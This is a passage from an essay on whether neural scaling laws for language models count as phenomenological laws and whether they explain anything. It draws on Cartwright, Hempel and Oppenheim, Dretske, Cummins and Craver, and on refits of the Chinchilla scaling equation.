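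Physicists also work hard to exclude disturbances. Cartwright, in *The Dethronement of Laws in Science*, describes a Stanford experiment that put four gyroscopes into space to test whether their axes would turn slightly, as general relativity predicts. The team spent over twenty years trying to eliminate every other cause of turning. She concludes that precise laws hold in specially structured environments where scientists can describe all the causes at work, and that we can only speculate about whether similar order exists elsewhere. The physicists knew from established theory most of what could turn a gyroscope, but researchers who train networks have no comparable list and often learn of a disturbance only when a scaling curve bends.

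The overfitting that Kim and colleagues observed is a case of this kind, and they found a remedy. Weight decay is a setting that continually shrinks a network's parameters and so discourages it from memorising. They tuned it for each network size, together with the learning rate and the number of passes through the text. The best value for the largest networks was more than 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily with size, and they fitted

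L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's 0.34. Because the equation has three free constants and they fitted it to only four network sizes, its close match is weak evidence for a power law. The steady fall is better supported. Unlike the astronomers, who corrected their description of a machine that they could not alter, Kim and colleagues rebuilt theirs, and the new recipe had a different law.

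### Only the best runs count

A phenomenological law describes what happens, but a scaling fit describes only what happens in well-tuned runs, and most runs are not well tuned. When Lourie and colleagues chose hyperparameters at random, only 7.9 per cent of combinations for the 4-million-parameter network came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of prediction error) of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million parameters. Reading an unstated "usually" into the fit, as Cartwright does with the zoologist's sentence about knife fish, would not make it true. The fit looks more like the repaired law of gravitation, which holds only if no other forces are at work.

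The idealisation is mild in one respect, because researchers obtain the curve by selecting among real cases. The best of 256 runs is an actual network with a measured loss, unlike the ideal resistors in a physicist's model of an amplifier, which do not exist. The fit can therefore be literally true of the runs it covers. Some idealisation remains, because a search can miss the best settings and researchers only approach the lowest possible loss.

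Uneven tuning can also distort the result. If small networks are harder to tune and researchers search equally little at every scale, the small networks' losses will be too high and the curve too steep, which exaggerates the benefit of scale. A close fit does not rule out this error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports fits that account for at least 98 per cent of the variation in the data, with exponents estimated to within 0.001, but lists tuning, the assumed irreducible loss and the choice of dataset as the expected main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations.

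Researchers define good tuning without mentioning the curve, so a well-tuned run can still count against the fit. If "well tuned" meant "close to the curve", no run could, and the selection would disqualify the fit. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) defines the optimal hyperparameter as the one that gives the lowest loss at a particular model size and amount of data. Kim and colleagues searched until no increase or decrease in any single setting improved the network. Anyone can apply either standard at one scale without knowing the losses at the others.

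Researchers can also specify the tuning in advance. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) derives a rule for hyperparameters from smaller experiments and applies it to a 1.2-billion-parameter network. The resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best that a full search found. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a separate check in *Scaling with Collapse*. They plotted the loss throughout training and found that, after a simple rescaling, the curves for networks of different sizes coincide when and only when the hyperparameters are optimal for the amount of data. A developer can therefore look for signs of bad tuning without first comparing the final loss with the forecast.

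Dropping runs because the equation cannot fit them, however, limits where the law applies. Kim and colleagues report that Muennighoff and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law for repeated text in 2023, removed most of the runs that overfitted. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their equation did not fit such runs, and it may still describe the remaining ones well. But the law then covers only training that does not overfit, so anyone who uses it needs another way to predict whether a planned run will overfit.

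A scaling fit can therefore be a phenomenological law even if researchers select well-tuned runs, provided that the recipe includes the tuning procedure and that they fix this procedure without looking at the curve. Kepler's ellipses are just as conditional, since they require that no body other than the sun noticeably affects the planet's orbit. A run with a carelessly chosen learning rate is outside the fit's scope, so it does not refute the fit. If a run follows the whole recipe, passes an independent check on its tuning and still misses the forecast by more than the variation between repeated runs, the fit is wrong at that scale.

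## How well confirmed are the fits?

If scaling fits are phenomenological laws, belief in them should rest on direct and repeated tests, as it does for the phenomenological laws Cartwright describes. The direct test of a scaling fit is whether it predicts the result of a larger run. A close match to the runs used for fitting is much weaker evidence, because the constants were chosen to produce that match.

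Scaling fits are harder to test repeatedly than Fick's law, which any chemistry laboratory can check by measuring how fast sugar diffuses through water. Developers have usually changed the recipe by the time they train their next large model, so many fits are tested on at most one large model. Researchers do repeat the procedure of tuning small models, fitting a curve and extrapolating it. A string of successful forecasts therefore supports the procedure more than it supports any one set of constants.

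### Forecasts of larger runs

The most famous forecast concerned the loss of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, with an irreducible loss, to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began and used no partial results from that run. On the published graph, GPT-4 falls on the curve. However, OpenAI gave no figure for the error and withheld the model's size, data and compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or say exactly how close the forecast was.

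Later forecasts have published error figures. Marin's registered forecast for its largest Delphi model came within 0.2 per cent at 300 times the compute. It is probably the best of these forecasts, because the team could not quietly drop a failure and released the models, the code and the data behind its graphs. The fit in *Predict before you train* had an average error of 0.26 per cent over its five larger particle-physics models. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduces a new equation, Farseer, and tests it on six combinations of model size and data outside the fitted grid. One was a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the largest in the fit, and its forecast was off by 0.47 per cent. Farseer's average error was 0.50 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent for the Chinchilla equation.

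Marin also registered a forecast for a different architecture, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 16 billion out of 129 billion). Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252, but the final loss was lower. Although a lower loss is better, the gap is still a forecasting error, and the result confirms the fit only if the gap was small.

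### The Chinchilla data, fitted again

The most influential fit, by Hoffmann and colleagues, had the wrong constants. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the original runs from a graph that showed each run's loss by colour, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that used very little text for the size of the model and fitted the same equation to the other 240. The size exponent barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.348. The data exponent rose from 0.285, which the original paper printed as 0.28, to 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the data coefficient rose from 411 to 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

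There were two causes. The first was rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens because the exponent applies to such a large number. The second was that Hoffmann and colleagues' program averaged the mismatch over the runs instead of adding it up. This made the mismatch so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The early stop also explains why their stated uncertainty was so small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such narrow confidence intervals would have required about 600,000 training runs.

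For Chinchilla itself, the new constants give

L = 1.817 + 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The published constants gave 1.94, with about twice as much loss from the shortage of data as from the shortage of parameters. The two shortages now contribute about equally. The table below is calculated from the two equations, using the unrounded 2022 constants so that rounding doesn't affect the comparison.

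| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.00 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.05 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.08 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 | 0.10 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.12 |

The model in the top row lies well inside the fitted range, where the two equations agree to within 0.001, and they diverge only beyond that range. Under the new constants, a gap of 0.05 is a third of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and a developer would need about ten times as much compute to lower the loss by that amount. Because so much of the loss is irreducible, percentage errors make forecasts look more accurate than they are. At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 0.2 per cent in the total loss corresponds to roughly 15 per cent more compute, which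 is still very good, but an error of 2.7 per cent corresponds to ten times as much compute.

The re-analysis rejected the 2022 constants but supported the paper's practical advice. Those constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens of text per parameter, yet Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio that their two other methods had suggested. The new constants also imply about 20, but not precisely. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that any ratio between 4 and 40 is compatible with their fit. Restoring the five runs they had excluded, a fiftieth of the data, raised the data exponent again, to 0.45, a change of more than four times its stated standard error.

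### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The dispute between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues was about how the best model size grows with compute. Both groups wrote this as a power law,

N_best ∝ C^g

where g may be called the allocation exponent. In the Chinchilla equation it equals b / (a + b), so it depends on how the exponents for size and data compare. Kaplan and colleagues put g at 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.5.

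*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* traces the difference through more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The researchers began with a recipe close to that of Kaplan and colleagues and found a g of 0.84 on one set of web text and 0.86 on another. This was near the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had obtained before they adjusted for batch size. They then corrected the recipe step by step:

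- Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the network's last layer, which produces the scores for each possible next token. The omission understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Including it brought g down to 0.70.
- The learning rate rose gradually during a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. Small models needed extra text just to get through it. A warm-up in proportion to model size brought g to 0.60.
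- Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size brought g to 0.50 on the first set of text and 0.52 on the second.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the way the learning rate falls during training. But matching that fall to the length of each run moved g only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final figures came from runs in which the learning rate did not fall.

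Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the parameters in a network's embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large network's parameters, but half the total in a network with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla equation without the embedding parameters and simulated 20 models across the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The relation between best size and compute was no longer a power law, but a straight line fitted over that range had a slope of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. They also trained five very small networks and found a g of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

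Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, but in the larger set of experiments, warm-up and tuning together changed g more than counting did. The two explanations may differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted for batch size. In both explanations, the errors came from details that matter a great deal in small networks but very little in large ones.

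The quality of the fit would not have revealed these errors. On the first set of text, the uncorrected line, with a slope of 0.84, accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation, and the corrected line, with a slope of 0.50, accounted for 99.7 per cent. A close straight-line fit on logarithmic axes is therefore poor evidence that the slope will hold for larger models. The uncorrected slope led developers to build models that were too large for their training text.

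### How carefully do researchers fit?

Errors like these are hard to find when a paper leaves out the details. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 45 give a quantified law, but only 28 describe the fitting procedure and only 19 include the analysis code. Most report no meaningful check of the law. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and researchers have not agreed on how far beyond the data a law can be extended.

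Li and colleagues also fitted their own scaling laws to the reconstructed Chinchilla data and two other sets of runs, changing one choice at a time. Every choice they examined affected the result. With the Chinchilla data, a search that began from the published constants ended almost where it started, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a closer fit. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the recommended ratio of text to parameters.

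Some methods are biased even when the data are perfect. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a popular shortcut used by researchers at DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, among others. They train models of several sizes at each compute budget, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. But the true curve is lopsided unless the exponents for size and data are equal, so the parabola's lowest point slightly misses the optimum. With noise-free data from the Chinchilla equation, and sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, the error is about 4 per cent. It is the same at every budget, so it affects the coefficient but not the allocation exponent.

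The error was larger with real data from Meta's Llama 3 models, where many of the sizes were not centred on the optimum. The shortcut recommended about 60 per cent more text than a direct fit of the whole equation. This would waste only 6.5 per cent of the compute, because the loss changes slowly near the optimum, but Czech and colleagues estimate that the waste would cost about 1.4 million dollars at Llama 3's scale. When they removed the off-centre and nearly flat curves, the two methods agreed almost exactly.

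The same flatness helps to explain why advice based on Chinchilla has held up so well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts of Hoffmann and colleagues' models can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 per cent. None of the five constants changed significantly between readings, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

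Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every N by the same factor c does no harm to the exponent, because

A / (cN)^a = (A / c^a) / N^a

and the coefficient absorbs the change. Adding the same number to every N is another matter, since it alters small models much more than large ones. As the added number went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted size exponent went from 0.20 to 0.48. That is an extreme distortion when the smallest model has 42 million parameters, but leaving out the embeddings is a mistake of the same general kind. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla. Their results support this for the ratio of text to parameters better than for the exponents.

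### Rival equations

A better fitting method cannot correct an equation that has the wrong form. The irreducible loss, which the equations of Kaplan and colleagues lacked, is one part of the Chinchilla equation that is clearly justified. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted curves to five small language models and forecast the loss of three larger ones on a word-prediction task. Without an irreducible loss, the power law forecast a loss 0.50 too low for the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters. Including one reduced the average error from 22 per cent to 6 per cent on one version of the models and to 10 per cent on another.

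It is less clear that the remaining part has to be a power law. In another test, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* uses the 221 Chinchilla runs with at most 4 billion parameters to forecast 23 larger ones. A power law had an average error of 1.34 per cent, while a quadratic in the logarithms of the variables, which is not a power law, had an average error of 0.79 per cent. A quadratic cannot be right at every scale, because it must eventually turn upwards or drop below any possible floor. But the largest Chinchilla runs have only about four times as many parameters as the largest in the fit, and over that range the two forms are hard to tell apart.

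Other researchers keep power laws but allow the exponent to change. A broken power law has one exponent over one range of scale and another beyond it, with a smooth bend between them. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simple version to compare optimisers,

L = E + A / C^a + B / C^b

in which the term with the larger exponent fades first and leaves the slower one to dominate. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four equations for networks that predict the properties of materials. The loss followed a broken power law as the amount of data grew, but an ordinary power law with an irreducible loss as the number of parameters grew.

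Some changes to training seem to require a new equation. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports that the standard Chinchilla form fitted badly for networks designed to tolerate faults, with errors that followed a clear curve as model size increased. Adding a term for this curvature reduced the errors to about the size of the ordinary variation between repeated runs. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an equation that covers several resources and settings at once, including cases in which the loss falls and then rises, and reports considerably better extrapolation than earlier forms.

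These equations get their accuracy from extra constants. The Chinchilla equation has five. Bryant and Liu count nine in Farseer and, in the general broken power law, three plus another three for each bend. Extra constants nearly always improve the fit to existing runs, so only forecasts of new runs can show that they capture something real. Farseer forecasts new runs well, but the people who proposed it also chose the tests, and the same is true of the unified equation. Neither has yet been tested with a registered forecast like Marin's.

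### The shape, the exponents and long extrapolation

The general shape of the curve is well confirmed. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) call the scaling laws a "remarkably consistent empirical finding", and the forecasts support this. Under a fixed and well-tuned recipe, loss falls smoothly, each doubling of a resource brings a smaller improvement than the last, and a power law with an irreducible loss usually describes the fall to within a few per cent. Researchers have found this in text, particle physics and materials science. It is still unclear whether the fall is exactly a power law, because quadratics and broken power laws have also been successful.

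The exponents are much less secure. Reasonable treatments of the same Chinchilla runs give a data exponent of 0.28, 0.37 or 0.45. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) sets the exponents for both model size and data at one third for theoretical reasons, and still finds good agreement with the Chinchilla and Farseer data after leaving out Chinchilla runs with too little text. One third is within two standard errors of both exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. The data therefore cannot distinguish a special value such as one third from nearby values, and a theory that predicts an exponent between 0.3 and 0.4 gains little support from matching the data.

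Extrapolation has a good record up to a few hundred times the compute in the fit, where several forecasts have come within 1 per cent. GPT-4 is the only example here at 10,000 times, and its error is unpublished. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates. An error of 0.02 in an exponent changes its term by about 10 per cent when the resource increases a hundredfold and about 20 per cent when it increases ten-thousandfold. These figures assume that the equation keeps its form, and the fit could not reveal a bend that begins beyond the largest run.

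Uncertainty about the irreducible loss is more serious for estimating how much improvement is left. Inside the fitted range, a wrong value has little effect on predictions because the other constants compensate for it. This is why the 2022 and 2024 equations can agree so closely on a model with a billion parameters. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the 2024 equation gives a reducible loss of only 0.07, and the standard error of the irreducible loss is 0.03. A forecast could therefore be within 2 per cent of the true total loss and still be wrong by almost half about the remaining improvement. No single run can measure the irreducible loss directly, because that would take unlimited parameters and text.

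## Does a scaling fit explain anything, or does it only need explaining?

Hoffmann and colleagues' equation gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla. Suppose a measurement agreed, and someone asked why Chinchilla's loss had this value. One answer is to state Chinchilla's size, the amount of text it trained on, and the equation, which gives the loss of any model trained with the same recipe. The value of 1.94 then follows by arithmetic. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a deduction explains its conclusion or only restates, in more general terms, what needed explaining.

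### Explanation by deduction

On the covering-law account, the deduction does explain, because to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave the classic statement of this account in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They begin with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the heat reaches the glass first. The glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury, which then warms and expands more than the glass did. The laws of thermal expansion, together with the facts about this thermometer, imply that the mercury will first drop and then rise.

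They set four requirements. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. The deduction of Chinchilla's loss meets the first three. The loss can't be deduced from the numbers of parameters and tokens without the equation, and anyone with enough compute can test the equation by training another model.

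The deduction probably fails the fourth requirement, that its premises be true, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants were wrong. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong evidence instead of truth, but then an explanation could be correct at first and become incorrect when new evidence arrived. Their example is Bode's formula for the planets' distances from the sun, which the evidence of the 1770s supported and the discovery of Neptune refuted. In their view, the formula was never a law, although it was once reasonable to think so. By the same standard, the 2022 equation never explained Chinchilla's loss, however close the measured loss might have been to the predicted 1.94. The corrected constants give 1.97, and a deduction from them has a better chance of meeting the fourth requirement, provided that its conclusion allows for the small variation between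 repeated runs.

It is also doubtful whether the equation is a law. "Every apple in this basket is red" may be true, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of why one of the apples is red. Hempel and Oppenheim object that the sentence covers a limited number of objects and mentions a particular basket. Kepler's laws also cover a limited set of planets, but Hempel and Oppenheim accept them as derivative laws because they follow from wider laws that have no such limit. A scaling fit mentions a particular recipe and body of text, as the apple sentence mentions a particular basket, but it also covers any number of models that nobody has trained. It would count as a derivative law if it followed from general laws about how networks learn, but researchers have not agreed on what those laws are.

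Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in timing. If so, Marin's accurate forecast of its largest Delphi model's loss became an explanation of that loss as soon as training ended. This standard for explanation is too weak. Friedman (1974) points out in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that a falling barometer gives people good grounds to expect a storm but no understanding of why it occurs. The philosopher William Alston makes the general point that knowing a law holds does not guarantee an explanation of every case under it. For example, people outside OpenAI cannot deduce GPT-4's loss from the company's power law because they do not know how much compute the model took.

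### Why are all the apples red?

Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, denies that a generalisation can explain its instances. If all humans are mortal, it follows that you are mortal, but the generalisation does not even suggest why. If a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, the fact that all ten tosses were heads guarantees that the tenth was heads but does not explain it. Dretske compares this inference to deriving a statement from a longer one that already contains it.

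Dretske concludes that a law must be more than a generalisation. In his view, a law states a relation between properties, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, and the generalisation about individual gases is only a consequence. A law lets people infer what would happen in cases that never occur, which a mere generalisation does not. If every dog ever born at sea happened to be a cocker spaniel, nobody would conclude that dachshunds bred on a ship would have spaniel puppies. Replacing a description in a law with another that applies to the same things can also leave a mere generalisation. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If diamonds happened to be the only things that people mined in a rock called kimberlite, then everything mined in kimberlite would have that index, but this would not be a law.

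Dretske admits he has no proof that a relation between properties can constrain the things that have them, and relies on an analogy with government. An American president must consult Congress on certain matters because of how the law relates the presidency to Congress, and anyone else who became president would have to do the same. The analogy leaves the relation rather obscure, but his two signs are useful even to readers who do not accept his theory.

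Scaling fits do fairly well at identifying what affects the loss and at predicting what would happen in untried cases. If a laboratory always trained larger models on proportionally more chips, an equation in the number of chips would match its losses as well as one in the number of parameters. But spreading the same training run over more chips would leave the loss about the same, whereas adding parameters would lower it. Researchers can tell the difference because they choose the size of the model and the amount of text, and can change one while keeping the other fixed. Developers also use the equations to predict the losses of models they will never train, which would make little sense if the equations only summarized past runs.

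Dretske's argument about evidence also applies here. If we know a coin is fair, nine heads in a row are no evidence about the tenth toss. They become evidence only if we suspect the coin is biased, since a bias would explain the first nine tosses and affect the tenth. Someone who extends a scaling fit to 300 times the compute similarly assumes that something about training produced the curve and will continue to produce it. That assumption may be reasonable even though nobody can yet identify the cause, but the fit's credibility then depends on an explanation that the fit doesn't provide.

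### Effects and mechanisms

Dretske thinks that genuine laws explain, but Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, denies that any law does. In his view, laws describe what happens, and to explain it we have to find out how the thing works. Psychologists, Cummins notes, usually call their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, for instance, people who watch a speaker's mouth tend to hear the consonant that the mouth appears to form. Saying that it was the McGurk effect doesn't explain what someone heard. Cummins compares this to the explanation given by Molière's doctors, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

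An example from physics looks more like a scaling fit. Balmer's formula,

λ = 3645.6 · n² / (n² − 4)

gives the wavelengths of a series of lines in the light from hydrogen, in units of a ten-billionth of a metre, for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on. With n = 3 it gives about 6,562, which is the position of a bright red line. The lines confirm the formula very well, but no one thinks that it explains why they are where they are. Cummins adds that prediction and explanation can come apart in both directions. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. We understand quite well why a falling leaf swirls, but we cannot predict its path.

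Cummins makes an exception for the most basic laws of physics, which apply to everything and may not depend on anything more basic. Other laws hold only for a special kind of system because of how its parts work together. Suppose one calculating machine multiplies by the method taught in school and another by repeated addition. The second machine takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, and the first does not. That pattern is an effect of repeated addition, and we explain it by describing how the machine works.

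Scaling fits belong with these special laws. They hold for networks of a certain kind, trained in a certain way, presumably because of how those networks learn. So Cummins would regard the small exponents in the Chinchilla equation much like the second machine's timing, as a pattern to explain by examining the system that produces it.

The most detailed case for this view comes from neuroscience. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The pulse occurs because the membrane around the fibre lets sodium and then potassium ions through. Hodgkin and Huxley represented the membrane's permeability to potassium with a variable raised to the fourth power, and its permeability to sodium with a second variable cubed and multiplied by a third. From these equations they could derive the pulse's shape,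 its speed and much else. The derivation also uses established laws of physics and chemistry, so Craver's *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* calls it an apparent "dream case" of covering-law explanation in biology.

Yet Hodgkin and Huxley denied that their equations explained the changes in permeability. They called the equations an empirical description and thought that quite different ones could have matched the data equally well. They pictured particles moving within the membrane, but said that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture. Craver (2006) recounts in *When mechanistic models explain* that the explanation came later, when biologists identified membrane proteins that form channels for particular ions and open and close as the voltage changes. Craver calls a model phenomenal if it reproduces what a system does without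 describing the mechanism responsible, and counts Ptolemy's planetary circles and Balmer's formula as examples.

Scaling fits closely resemble the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Researchers adjusted the exponents in the Chinchilla equation to match measured losses, as Hodgkin and Huxley chose their powers to match measured currents. Another equation, a quadratic in the logarithms, forecast the larger Chinchilla runs somewhat better than a power law did. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted one term of their equation as the loss added by limited model size and another as the loss added by limited training text, but the equation's accuracy is weak evidence for that interpretation.

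Craver's verdict on Hodgkin and Huxley is controversial. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* argues that they left out the molecular details on purpose, and that their model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. This defence is harder to make for a scaling fit. Hodgkin and Huxley could tell apart by experiment the sodium and potassium currents that their model represents with separate terms. Researchers who train networks measure only the total loss and rely on the fit to divide it into a part due to network size and a part due to training text.

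### Many facts from one equation

One reply to these objections is that a law explains by unifying. Friedman argues that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we must accept without explanation. He is mainly interested in how laws explain other laws. For example, the motion of molecules accounts for both the boiling of water and the behaviour of gases, so someone who accepts the molecular theory is left with fewer unconnected regularities. Philip Kitcher later proposed a related account, in which scientists explain many things by reusing a few patterns of argument.

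The account has to rule out trivial deductions. If we join Kepler's laws and Boyle's law into one statement, we can deduce Kepler's laws from it, but we have explained nothing. Hempel and Oppenheim saw this difficulty but did not solve it. Friedman answers that the combined statement does not reduce the number of things we have to accept independently, because it still contains two.

The Chinchilla equation does achieve some unification of the kind that Friedman wanted. Researchers had found by direct experiment that every compute budget has a best model size, and that this size grows roughly as the square root of compute. Both facts follow from the equation. With C = 6ND and a fixed budget, a model that is 1 per cent larger must train on about 1 per cent less text. The change lowers the size term, A / N^a, by about a per cent of its value and raises the data term, B / D^b, by about b per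 cent of its value. At the best size the two changes cancel, so that

a · A / N^a = b · B / D^b

Replacing D with C / 6N and solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C to the power b / (a + b), which is the allocation exponent. With the corrected constants it is 0.51, because the exponents for size and data are nearly equal. For Chinchilla, both sides of the condition are 0.028, so its compute was divided almost perfectly between size and text. For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.048, which means that Gopher was much too large for the text it trained on. The equation therefore explains why the best size grows as it does, just as Newton's laws explain why falling bodies obey Galileo's law.

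The unification does not extend much further, because each recipe needs its own constants. Listing a hundred fits for a hundred recipes would unify them no more than joining Kepler's laws to Boyle's unifies those laws, and the general power-law form does not imply the constants for any recipe. A theory that implied the exponents for many recipes would unify far more than any fit does.

Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, doubts that unification produces understanding. If we understand a fact only by relating it to other facts we already understand, then a theory's basic assumptions, which nothing explains, cannot give us any understanding, however few they are. Shaffer also argues that no scientific community has the computing power to find the simplest arrangement of everything it believes. The argument about computing power matters little here,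 since one equation with five constants is clearly simpler than a table of 400 losses. The argument about basic assumptions is more serious, because all five constants are unexplained. Friedman's response is that an explanation can start from a brute fact, as when physicists appeal to the behaviour of fundamental particles; otherwise there would be no explanations.

### What the loss depends on

A second reply is that a law explains an outcome if it shows what the outcome depends on. Siegel and Craver adopt the philosopher James Woodward's version of this test, in which an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different, and in particular if someone had intervened to change them. The barometer fails, since forcing the needle down does not bring on a storm. The gas law passes in Siegel and Craver's example of a girl who heats a balloon with a hair dryer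 until it pops. It explains the pop because it shows that the balloon would have expanded less if she had heated it less.

We can calculate a pendulum's period from its length or its length from its period, but as Craver notes, only the length is a cause. Similarly, we can solve the Chinchilla equation for the number of parameters, but a low loss does not make a model large. Experimenters know the direction of causation because they set the model size and the amount of training text, then measure the loss.

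This also weakens Cummins's comparison. A scaling fit contains quantities that people can change, so it is more like the gas law than like Balmer's formula or a tide table. In Balmer's formula, n only numbers the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, so no one can shift a line by adjusting it. Nor can anyone use a tide table to work out what the sea would do if the moon were closer. Even the McGurk effect explains more than Cummins allows, since it implies that the listener might have heard a different consonant if her eyes had been shut.

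The scaling fit offers an explanation of why Chinchilla should have a lower loss than Gopher, which was larger but trained on less text. With the corrected constants, the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Having fewer parameters adds 0.03 to Chinchilla's predicted loss, and having more text removes 0.06. With the published constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is also lower, but the difference is about twice as large. Both calculations assume that the two models were trained with the same recipe, but Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser for Chinchilla, and no one can tell from the equation how much that helped.

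The comparison is a better explanation than the one this section began with. About 92 per cent of Chinchilla's calculated loss is the irreducible loss, a constant that researchers estimated from the losses. The fit therefore does little to explain why the loss is 1.97 rather than, say, 1.5, beyond giving the constant as 1.82. When we compare two models, the constant cancels, and only the terms that depend on model size and the amount of training text remain.

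| Question | Answer from the Chinchilla fit |
|---|---|
| Why does Chinchilla have a lower loss than Gopher? | The extra text lowers the loss by more than the smaller size raises it. |
| What would twice as much text have done for Chinchilla? | It would have lowered the loss by about 0.02. |
| Why does the best model size grow roughly as the square root of compute? | The exponents for size and data are nearly equal. |
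| Why is the exponent for size about 0.35? | None. Researchers picked the value that matched the runs. |
| Why do the terms follow power laws? | None. Researchers chose the form of the equation before they fitted it. |
| What would a different optimiser or architecture have done? | None. The recipe stayed the same in all the runs. |
| Why did the model mispredict this word? | None. The loss is an average over many tokens. |

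Craver accepts that phenomenal models answer some questions of this kind, but argues that a description of the mechanism answers more of them because it shows when the regularity will fail. He cites an experiment by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept doing this. Developers made a similar mistake when they applied the 2020 advice on model size, which partly reflected quirks in the training of small networks, to much larger ones.

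### One law in two roles

Hempel and Oppenheim's examples show that a law can explain one thing and still need explaining. To someone in a rowing boat, the underwater part of an oar looks bent. Hempel and Oppenheim explain this by the law of refraction, which describes how light changes direction between water and air. They then ask why light obeys that law, and answer that light is a wave and that all waves of its type obey it. Craver says that people can apply the same law, which he calls Snell's law, without any idea why light bends. This is compatible with Hempel and Oppenheim's account, since the law can explain why the oar looks bent without explaining why light obeys it.

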